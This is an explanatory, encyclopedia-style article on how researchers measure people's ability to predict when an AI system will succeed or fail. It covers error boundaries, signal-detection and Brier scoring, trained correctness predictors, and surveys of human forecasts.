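# Measuring how well people can predict when an AI system will succeed or fail

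## What it means to predict an AI system's errors

Predicting an artificial intelligence (AI) system's errors means telling in advance which tasks the system will get wrong. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning measure how well people can do this, often by asking them to forecast whether a system will succeed on particular cases and comparing the forecasts with the results. The skill matters to anyone who gives work to an AI system or approves its output, such as a doctor whose software flags patients at risk, a programmer with a coding assistant, or a student who asks a chatbot homework questions. It is different from knowing how often the system is right, because users may be unable to predict when a system will fail even if it is right nearly all the time.

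### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two question-answering systems each score 80% on the same 100 questions, 20 of which ask for a date. The first system gets every date question wrong and everything else right. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing each question. A table of test scores would not show this difference.

The two systems are very different tools for a user. Someone who has worked out that the first system fails on dates can look dates up elsewhere and rely on the system for the other 80 questions, all of which it answers correctly. The second system's errors have no pattern to work out. If the user holds back 20 questions, however they are chosen, about 16 of the remaining 80 answers will still be wrong, and the only way to find them is to check all 80.

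The gap widens when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Suppose a user gains 1 unit from a right answer, loses 9 from a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing by doing without the system. Handing over a question that the system has probability *p* of getting right then brings *p* − 9(1 − *p*) units on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. (In general, with a gain *g* and a loss *l*, the threshold is *l*/(*g* + *l*).) The first system is above the threshold on every question that is not about dates, so a user who knows this gains 80 units by handing over only those questions. The second system has probability 0.8 on every question, which is below the threshold, and a user who handed over all 100 would lose 100 units.

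*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a separate research area, illustrates the point with six imaginary driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more on both. For the remaining two, no simple combination of bends and fog separates the good trips from the bad ones. The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest average forecasting error that any predictor can reach within a given budget of data, time and computing. Unpredictability is therefore relative to the forecaster, and a system that a statistical program can predict may still be unpredictable to a person, who has seen fewer cases and can hold less in memory.

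Predictability also doesn't guarantee quality, since a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable but useless. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because failures can be predictable.

### Mental models and error boundaries

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes mental models as simplified representations of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions. A person's mental model of an AI system is their working beliefs about what the system can and cannot do, which may be as simple as "it is bad at dates".

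Such beliefs have to match the system's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the mental model and the error boundary, using the example of a program that helps a doctor judge whether a patient is likely to need readmission to hospital. The error boundary is a function *f* that takes a patient *x* and the program's recommendation *h*(*x*), and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. In its simplest form, the mental model is a function *m* that takes *x′*, the features of the patient that the doctor can see, and returns "true" if the doctor trusts the program. A richer version could return a probability or take the program's stated confidence into account. If *m* and *f* always agree, the doctor overrides only the program's mistakes.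 Any disagreement means that the doctor either accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a correct one.

The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates the patients the program predicts will return from those it predicts will not. A doctor could know every recommendation in advance and still not know which ones were mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues name two properties of an error boundary that should affect how easily people learn it. Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. A program that errs on young patients with low blood pressure has a boundary with one clause and two conditions. If it also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, the boundary needs two clauses and four conditions, so it is less parsimonious. Stochasticity is how often similar cases get different results. If the program always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and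 never on anyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets one in ten of those patients right, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, and the doctor's rule will sometimes be wrong even though it is the best available. The system that fails on dates has a parsimonious, non-stochastic boundary. The other system's errors are completely stochastic, so it has no boundary to describe.

Stochasticity can have several causes. The designers may have accepted some mistakes in exchange for a simpler program. The outcome may depend partly on chance, or on facts the program lacks. Or the doctor and the program may have different information. For example, the program may have the latest test results, while the doctor knows that the patient skips their medication. Two patients whose test results differ can then look the same to the doctor, who can't see why the program succeeds with one and fails with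 the other. Giving the doctor more information would solve this last problem, but it would do little about chance.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having observed enough, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself. Someone who knows everything about a die still can't predict the next roll. A few dozen questions might remove a newcomer's epistemic uncertainty about the system that fails on dates, but no amount of observation would help them predict the random system's individual failures.

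Bansal and colleagues add a property of the task, dimensionality, which is the number of features that define each case. More features mean more candidate rules for a person to consider. If a rule says the system fails when two features have a particular combination of values, there are 12 possible rules with three yes-or-no features and 180 with ten.

These definitions suit programs that work on a fixed list of features, but even there, counting conditions does not capture how unusual the conditions are. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a game-playing AI that the researchers had rigged to fail when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. By the count above, that rule is as parsimonious as the one about young patients with low blood pressure. But a doctor already thinks in terms of age and blood pressure,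 while few players would think to check whether they had an odd number of marines. Noticing such a pattern is harder with a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in reply to written requests. Its input is free text rather than a list of features, so the user has to invent the category "questions about dates" before they can notice that the failures fall into it.

People bring expectations to an AI system, many of them based on what other people find hard, and these can be wrong. Researchers describe AI capabilities as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that a system may fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two aspects of the frontier matter to users: its alignment with what they already expected, and its clarity,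 meaning how certain they are about where it lies. Alignment lets a person generalise from few observations. Clarity can also come from long experience or conspicuous failures, neither of which requires the system to resemble a human. People rely on a pocket calculator without hesitation because they know what it does, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation.

A mental model can also become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines cases where developers update a system whose users have already learned its weaknesses. If an update fixes the first system's failures on dates but introduces ten failures on chemistry, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But a user who still avoids dates and trusts everything else now gets 70 right answers out of 80, down from 80 out of 80.

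### Four different predictions

Studies in this field use "predict" for different tasks. For example, the first system might be asked "In which year did the Thirty Years' War end?" The correct answer is 1648.

A person can forecast correctness by stating, before the system replies, whether it will get the question right. Anyone who has learned the rule about dates will say no. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected such forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely an LLM was to answer it correctly, then revised the estimate after seeing how the model had answered a different question.

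Once the system has replied "1658", a person can judge the answer itself, partly using information that has nothing to do with where the system tends to fail. Someone who remembers the date of the Peace of Westphalia can reject 1658 without knowing anything about the system. Someone who does not remember it may go by how confident the system's explanation sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with the model's explanation of its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues expected most participants to lack the expertise for the multiple-choice questions, so that the ratings would depend more on the explanation than on the participants' own knowledge.

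A person can also predict the output itself, in this case "1658", whether or not it is right. Research on explanations relies heavily on such simulation tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. A person can be able to predict outputs without being able to forecast correctness, or the reverse. Most people can forecast that a calculator will multiply two nine-digit numbers correctly without being able to say what it will display. Conversely, a nurse may know that a program recommends the standard dose for nearly every adult but not know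 for which adults that dose is a mistake. Someone who already knows the right answer can tell from a predicted output whether the system will be wrong. For example, Schuff and colleagues used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive, so anyone who could predict that label had also foreseen an error.

Finally, a person can estimate overall accuracy. An estimate of "about 80 out of 100" is exactly right for both of the systems above, but it doesn't help anyone tell which answers to doubt. Kelly and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of 12 trivia questions another person or an AI system had answered correctly. Each set of 12 kept to one topic, which made the estimate somewhat closer to a forecast for particular cases. A set made up entirely of dates would have revealed the first system's weakness. *Hallucinations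 Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for a model's confidence in its own answers, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which specific answers are errors.

Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. Schuff and colleagues measure the feeling with a questionnaire, asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." The answers show how well people think they can predict the system, but only their actual predictions can show whether they are right.

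### What an overseer needs to know

A person deciding whether to delegate a task must predict whether the system will answer correctly, because there is no answer to inspect yet. Vafa and colleagues model the decision as a threshold rule, in which the person hands over a question when they think the probability of success exceeds some level. They use this rule to show how a better system can produce worse results. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, while a user who concludes that the second can do mathematics in general will give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, the first model is right every time its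 user relies on it, and the second only two times in three. Overall accuracy would be enough for the person delegating only if they had to use the system for everything or not at all.

An overseer who doesn't have time to read every answer has to choose which ones to check by forecasting errors from the questions alone. Suppose the first system has answered 1,000 questions, 200 of them about dates, and the overseer can read 100 answers. An overseer who knows that the system gets dates wrong will open 100 answers to date questions and find 100 errors. With the random system, the overseer would find about 20 errors in 100 answers. If the system acts directly, by sending a payment or deleting a file, the overseer may have only the forecast to go on. In either situation, predicting the output helps only if the overseer can also tell whether that output would be wrong.

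Institutions have long put safeguards where they know people tend to make mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. They argue that AI mistakes are strange enough to need their own security systems, but they don't measure how well people foresee those mistakes.

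Several kinds of study measure how well people predict an AI system's errors, or something close to it. Surveys ask people whether a system will answer a given question correctly. Other studies compare what people find difficult with what the system gets wrong. These comparisons require some care because perceived difficulty differs from objective difficulty, as Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Perception of Difficulty*. In repeated trials, such as those of Bansal and colleagues, participants work with one system over many rounds and learn from its mistakes. Paid-choice experiments infer people's beliefs from how much they will pay. Anthis and colleagues, for example, had participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool that would earn them a reward if it succeeded. Trials of aids test whether explanations, confidence scores or teaching improve people's predictions,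 as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

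## How forecasts of correctness are scored

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and gets 80 right. Two people forecast the result of every task beforehand. Forecaster A said "right" each time. Forecaster B flagged 30 tasks as likely failures and said "right" for the other 70. Fifteen of the flagged tasks failed.

Suppose an AI system succeeded on 80 of 100 tasks. Forecaster A predicted success on every task, while forecaster B predicted failure on 30 tasks and success on the other 70. B was correct about 15 of the 30 flagged tasks and 65 of the others. Both forecasters were therefore 80% accurate, even though B foresaw 15 of the 20 failures and A foresaw none. They tied because they disagreed only on the flagged tasks, and each was correct about half of those. If 18 of the flagged tasks had succeeded, along with 62 of the others, B's accuracy would have dropped to 74%. The flags would still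 have been informative, since the system would have failed on 40% of the flagged tasks and only 11% of the rest.

A forecaster's accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of all cases that the system gets right. When the base rate is 80%, a forecaster can be 80% accurate by always predicting "right".

### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

Counting the system's successes and failures separately shows what B knows:

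| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B said "right" | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| B said "wrong" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of the system's successes that the forecaster called "right". For B, this is 65 out of 80, or 81%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the system's failures that the forecaster called "right". For B, this is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The share of failures foreseen is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 75% for B. A's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. The term "false alarm" comes from signal detection theory. The "signal" in these studies is a correct answer, so a false alarm is a failure that the forecaster missed.

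In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) used both rates to score 200 participants, who judged whether an AI's answer was correct across 50 trials. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50%, so a participant who always gave the same judgment would be correct only half the time. This removes A's advantage, but it also makes the AI much less accurate than most systems people would choose to use.

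Neither rate is enough alone, since always saying "right" guarantees a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of discrimination called d-prime, written *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area under the curve lies below the centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the centre, so *z*(0.84) is about 1. For B, *z*(0.8125) is 0.89 and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, so *d′*, the difference between them, is about 1.56.

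The formula comes from a simple model of yes-or-no judgements. Each task gives the forecaster an impression of how likely the system is to succeed, and the forecaster says "right" when that impression is above a cut-off. The impressions from tasks the system will get right form one bell curve, and those from tasks it will get wrong form another, equally wide but centred lower. B said "right" for 81% of the successes, so B's cut-off is 0.89 standard deviations below the centre of the upper curve. B also said "right" for 25% of the failures, so the cut-off is 0.67 standard deviations above the centre of the lower curve. The two centres are therefore 1.56 standard deviations apart, and this distance is *d′*. If *d′* were 0, the curves would coincide and the forecaster couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart.

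In this model, *d′* stays the same when a forecaster becomes more or less cautious, but accuracy changes. If B raised the cut-off until only 10% of the failures were above it, B would predict 18 of the 20 failures but wrongly flag 31 of the 80 successes, and accuracy would fall to 67%. If B lowered the cut-off until half the failures were above it, B would predict only 10 failures but accuracy would rise to 85%, so ranking forecasters by accuracy would favour the version of B who misses more failures.

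A's *d′* is undefined because *z*(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each cell of the table before calculating the rates. That gives A a *d′* of about 0.5, but only because the system has more successes than failures. A does not distinguish successes from failures, so a small positive *d′* from someone who nearly always says "right" may not reflect any real discrimination.

The number of failures also limits how precisely anyone can measure a forecaster. B's 75% is based on only 20 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. A system that is right 95% of the time would produce only five failures in 100 tasks. Researchers studying highly accurate systems must therefore collect many more forecasts or deliberately include more tasks that the systems get wrong.

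### Probabilities and the Brier score

A yes-or-no forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Someone who predicts failure might think the AI system has an even chance of success, or might be certain it will fail. If forecasters give probabilities instead, researchers can calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

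Someone who gives every task a probability of 0.8 is off by 0.2 on the 80 successes and by 0.8 on the 20 failures. The Brier score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. Suppose B gives the flagged tasks 0.5 and the others 0.93, which is close to the 65 out of 70 that succeed. The flagged tasks contribute 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. The others contribute 65 × 0.0049 for the successes and 5 × 0.8649 for the failures, or about 4.6. B's Brier score is (7.5 + 4.6) / 100, or about 0.12.

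The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for programs that predict the errors of LLMs. To separate the two, group together all the tasks that received the same forecast. If group *k* has *n* tasks, a forecast *f* and an observed success rate *o*, and if *q* is the base rate and *N* the total number of tasks, then:

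Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *o*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*o* − *q*)²

The first term is the score of someone who knows the base rate and nothing else, which is 0.16 in the example. The second is a penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when every group succeeds as often as the forecaster said it would. The third is a credit for discrimination, which grows as the groups' success rates move away from the base rate. B's two groups succeed 50% and 93% of the time, so the credit is (30 × 0.09 + 70 × 0.0165) / 100, or about 0.039. Five ways of forecasting the same 100 tasks show how the terms combine:

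| Forecast | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 1 for every task | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 if flagged, 0.93 otherwise | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.121 |
| 0.2 if flagged, 0.99 otherwise | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.151 |
| 0 if flagged, 1 otherwise | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.200 |

The forecasts in the last three rows are based on the same flags, so they earn the same credit, but the more extreme probabilities lose much or all of it. In the bottom row, B forecasts only 0 or 1 and scores no better than someone who is certain that every task will succeed. The Brier score for such forecasts is the error rate, so A and B tie again.

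Recalibration can repair the fourth row. A researcher who notices that B's "0.2" tasks succeed half the time can replace 0.2 with 0.5, and can likewise replace 0.99 and 0.93 with the success rates observed for those tasks. But changing these values cannot separate the 15 flagged tasks that succeeded from the 15 that failed. Similarly, Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* that simple adjustments made afterwards can often improve the calibration of an AI's confidence in its own answers, while better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training.

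Brier scores for different systems aren't directly comparable, because the first term depends on the base rate. For a system that is right 95% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0475. A forecaster who scored 0.12 on that system would have done much worse than the constant forecast, whereas 0.12 is a good score in the example. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that always forecasting the base rate gives 0 and perfect foresight gives 1. B's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.93 score about 0.33 on this scale.

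### Measuring discrimination and calibration separately

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC or AUROC, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen success of the system a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every success ranked above every failure.

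The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. B gives the success a higher probability in 975 of them, the failure a higher probability in 75, and both the same probability in 550. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (975 + 275) / 1,600, or 0.78. A constant forecast ties every pair and gets 0.5. Ties are common when people use only a few round numbers, so it matters how a study treats them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) prints a version of the formula that gives no credit for ties. Taken literally, it would give B 0.61 and the constant forecast 0.

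The "curve" is a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off for saying "right" moves from strict to lenient. If the bell-curve model holds, *d′* determines the whole curve, and the area under it is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. B's *d′* of 1.56 converts to an AUC of 0.87. This is higher than 0.78 because the conversion relies on the assumption that B has a finer sense of risk than the flags reveal and could tell, even among the flagged tasks, which were the most doubtful. Only more detailed forecasts could test that assumption.

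Only the order of the forecasts affects the AUC. B would get 0.78 whether the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.93 or 0.01 and 0.02. The order may be enough for a user who wants to know which answers to doubt first, but a user deciding whether a task is safe enough to hand over needs accurate probabilities.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. The researcher sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed success rate, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. B's ECE is about 0.001 when B uses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.93, and 0.13 when B uses 0.2 and 0.99. The constant forecast of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't mean that a person can predict failures.

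Participants who answer only "right" or "wrong" give no probabilities to sort. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers sorted the trials by the confidence that the AI displayed, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Within each of the 11 bins they compared the AI's actual accuracy with the share of its answers that participants judged correct:

ECE = Σ (trials in bin / all trials) × |AI's accuracy in bin − share judged correct in bin|

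This adaptation can penalise good decisions. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of the trials in some bin. A participant who says "right" on all of them will be correct 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the confidence score, but the measure gives them a gap of 0.3. One who says "right" on a random 70% of the trials has no gap but is correct only 58% of the time. The problem was probably small in this experiment, because the confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been 97% accurate. It would be larger with less informative scores.

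Small samples also distort ECE. If a perfectly calibrated person gives five tasks a probability of 0.8, the gap between that forecast and the observed success rate will still average 0.13, because the two match only when exactly four tasks succeed. Fifty forecasts spread over 11 bins leave about five in each. Pooling participants reduces the distortion, but one person's overconfidence can then cancel out another's underconfidence.

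Calibration and discrimination can change independently. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Because the agents rated themselves, these results don't show how well people would have predicted their success.

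Rabanser and colleagues also found that faulty marking can make a good forecaster look bad. Earlier researchers had identified errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark. The agents' calibration looked better on the 26 sound tasks. This is because an agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong, as would a person who predicted that the agent would succeed.

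### Proper and linear scoring

A scoring rule can influence what people report, especially if their pay depends on it. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score has this property. Suppose someone believes that a task has probability *p* of success and reports *r*. The score they should expect is:

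*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the second term on the right, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

A linear rule uses the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. The expected score is then *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. This is a straight line in *r*, so participants get the lowest expected score by reporting 1 if they believe success is more likely than failure, and 0 if they believe it is less likely. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.42, and a report of 1 has 0.30. Participants who understand the rule should therefore exaggerate, and those who don't will lose money by reporting honestly. In the example of 100 tasks, B's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.93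 have an average linear error of 0.24. Giving every task a 1 has an average error of 0.20, so the linear rule ranks someone who knows nothing about individual tasks above B, who knows something about them.

Li and Steyvers paid people a one-cent bonus for each correct yes-or-no answer. This is a sound way to learn which outcome people think is more likely, but it can't reveal how likely they think it is. When a system is right on 80% of tasks, someone who thinks a task is unusually risky, with a 60% chance of success, should still answer "right". A study that pays this way could therefore conclude that people foresee few failures even when they have noticed which tasks are risky.

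The Brier score gives only a weak incentive for precision. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 scores only 0.01 worse on average. Participants may reasonably decide that choosing between the two isn't worth the effort, and many will round.

### Limits set by chance

Poor scores can mean that people have missed a pattern in the system's failures or that there is no pattern to find. Running the system several times on the same task helps to tell which. An LLM's output is usually partly random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it solves a task on 70% of attempts, the best forecast for a single attempt is 0.7, and the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Nobody can do better on average without information about how a particular attempt will go.

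Across many tasks, the lowest expected Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each task's success rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies tests of code written by LLMs, calculates this average to separate randomness within each problem from differences between problems. The two add up to *q*(1 − *q*), the expected score of always forecasting the average success rate *q*. A forecaster can therefore improve on that constant forecast only by using differences between tasks, and the share of the total due to these differences measures how predictable the system could be.

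The two question-answering systems described earlier are opposite extremes. For the system that fails on dates, every *p* is 0 or 1, so the randomness is zero and a perfect forecaster would score 0. For the system that fails at random, every *p* is 0.8, so the randomness is 0.16 and no one can do better than forecasting 0.8 every time.

B's score of 0.12 could also have two explanations. Repeated runs might show that each flagged task succeeds about half the time and each of the others about 93% of the time. The limit would then also be 0.12, and B's forecasts would already be as good as possible. Or the same 20 tasks might fail on every run, in which case the limit would be 0 and B would have missed whatever distinguishes the 15 flagged tasks that fail from the 15 that succeed. B's forecasts and the first set of results would be the same in both cases.

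Some published measures of consistency can supply this limit. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, which gives 1 for a system whose results never vary and 0 for one that succeeds on exactly half its attempts at every task. Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), a consistency of *C* implies a lowest expected Brier score of (1 − *C*)/4. Five runs make a system look more consistent than it is. The estimated randomness comes out on average at four-fifths of its true value, so it needs multiplying by 1.25. (With one run per task, the estimate would always be zero.)

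Consistency was low for all 15 models, including recent ones, even though the researchers turned off random word choice wherever the settings allowed it. The remaining variation can come from the hardware and from how busy the servers are. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) also reports low consistency when small models answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. People who use a chatbot with its ordinary settings may see more variation than these tests measured.

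An AI system can give consistent answers that are wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three LLMs selected genes from tables of statistical results and chose nearly the same genes each time they received the same input. Some of their selections had no genes in common with the reference list. Randomness in a system's output can't explain why someone failed to predict an error that the system makes every time.

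The limit also depends on what counts as success. If success on the 70% task means getting at least three of five independent attempts right, the probability rises to 0.84 and the lowest expected score falls to 0.14. If one correct attempt out of five is enough, the probability is above 0.99 and the lowest expected score is close to 0. Forecasters need to know which definition applies, and the repeated runs must be scored by the same one.

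### Trained predictors as a benchmark

Repeated runs show how much of a system's behaviour is random, but they don't show whether anyone could predict the rest from the information available. Training a computer program to make the same forecasts gives some evidence about that. If the program forecasts well from the question text alone, the text contains useful clues that people who forecast badly are missing.

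Pacchiardi and colleagues trained programs to predict the successes of 41 LLMs. They combined four ways of turning a question into numbers with three standard statistical methods, which gave 12 programs for each LLM and 492 in all. Each program learned from one LLM's results on some questions in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and then forecast that LLM's results on other questions without seeing its answers. Most did about as well as guessing or a constant forecast. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15, both well below B's figures in the example. The programs did even worse on a different set of reasoning problems.

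Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many tasks a user could keep while holding errors below a chosen level. With B's flags, a user who tolerates 10% errors can keep 70 of the 100 tasks, since only 5 of those 70 fail. With A's forecasts, the user has no way to reach 10%. In the experiment, the best combinations did well when the user tolerated 20% errors, but the number of tasks the user could keep dropped sharply at 10% and 5%. Doing well at 20% required little predictive skill, because the most accurate LLM was already right on 75% of the questions.

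One of the best predictors confidently predicted success on some questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and these tended to be short and apparently straightforward. The questions on which it predicted failure but GPT-4o succeeded were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues thought the predictor's estimates were reasonable and attributed the surprises to GPT-4o. A person who judged by how hard the questions looked might have made similar mistakes.

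A stronger predictor forecast correctness better, though on a different test. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM on records of which questions eight LLMs, including itself, had answered correctly on MMLU, an older test of the same kind. When predicting whether one of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B, was correct, the trained model achieved an AUC of 0.78 from the question alone, 0.85 when it also saw which option Llama had chosen, and 0.89 when it saw the full written response. In studies of people, participants who forecast before the system replies should therefore be compared with 0.78, and those who judge a finished answer with 0.89.

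Xiao and colleagues also tested whether an LLM can predict its own errors better than another model can. They trained two large models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to forecast their own successes and each other's from the questions alone. When predicting whether Llama would succeed, Llama was 77.6% accurate and Qwen was 78.2% accurate. Llama had answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so both predictors were about as accurate as Forecaster A. Both had AUCs of about 0.75, which means they could somewhat distinguish the questions Llama got right from those it got wrong, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

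LLMs have also forecast their own results without being trained to do so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most did better than chance at identifying which ones. An LLM's forecast of its own success is a convenient comparison for people's forecasts, but there is no reason to treat it as the best available.

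On new material, a trained predictor may still rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct, but estimate those probabilities poorly. When Xiao and colleagues moved their model from MMLU to a set of trivia questions, its AUC was 0.896, almost identical to the 0.895 of a predictor trained on trivia. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

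Other predictors use information that no user can see. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted a simple formula to the numbers inside an LLM after it had read a mathematics question and before it began to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, the formula's AUC fell from 0.78 at the lowest setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible formula using the same numbers still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so most of the apparent unpredictability was due to the weakness of the simpler formula. The AUC of a program that used only the words of the question, roughly the information a person would have, fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

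A trained program's failure to predict a system is therefore weaker evidence than its success. Suppose that people's forecasts on the 100 tasks score 0.15, a trained program's score 0.12, and repeated runs put the best possible score at 0.05. The constant forecast scores 0.16, so people have gained 0.01 out of a possible 0.11. The program has gained 0.04, so at least that much is achievable. The remaining 0.07 may depend on facts missing from the question or on a pattern that a better predictor would find, since the limit of 0.05 already accounts for chance in the system's answers.

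A program's success at predicting correctness does not show that people could learn to do as well. Xiao and colleagues trained their model on nearly 10,000 marked answers from each of eight LLMs, whereas the participants in *Learning to Trust* had 50 trials. A real pattern that emerges only over thousands of cases may be of no use to someone who has seen a few dozen.

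## Surveys that ask whether a system will answer a given question correctly

Most people form their first opinion of an AI system from a handful of its answers, whereas a trained program can learn from thousands of marked ones. Surveys measure what people expect at that stage. Researchers give respondents little or no evidence about the system, ask for a forecast, and either compare it with the system's results or see how it changes when they show respondents some evidence. Kelly and colleagues asked for estimated scores on sets of trivia questions, while Vafa and colleagues asked about one question at a time. The language models in both studies are now obsolete, but the findings about how people reason from one performance to another are more durable.

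### Estimating scores for people and AI

In January 2023, Kelly and colleagues recruited 203 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated how many of the 12 they had answered correctly and how many another "agent" had. The agent was an AI system for half the participants and a real person with an invented name, such as Anna or Felix, for the rest. Participants received $7, plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on how accurately they estimated the agent's scores.

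Two-thirds of the participants learned their own true score and the other agent's after each set. The remaining third received no feedback, so their estimates show what people expected before seeing evidence.

The researchers matched the people and the AI systems on accuracy. They took the five best and five worst performers from a pilot study of 34 people, then ran six versions of two question-answering programs and chose, for each topic, the version whose accuracy was closest to that of the people. The top performers and the AI matched to them both averaged 77.6% across the four topics, and the bottom performers and the AI matched to them both averaged 43.8%. Because accuracy was matched, any higher scores participants gave the AI came from their belief that it was an AI.

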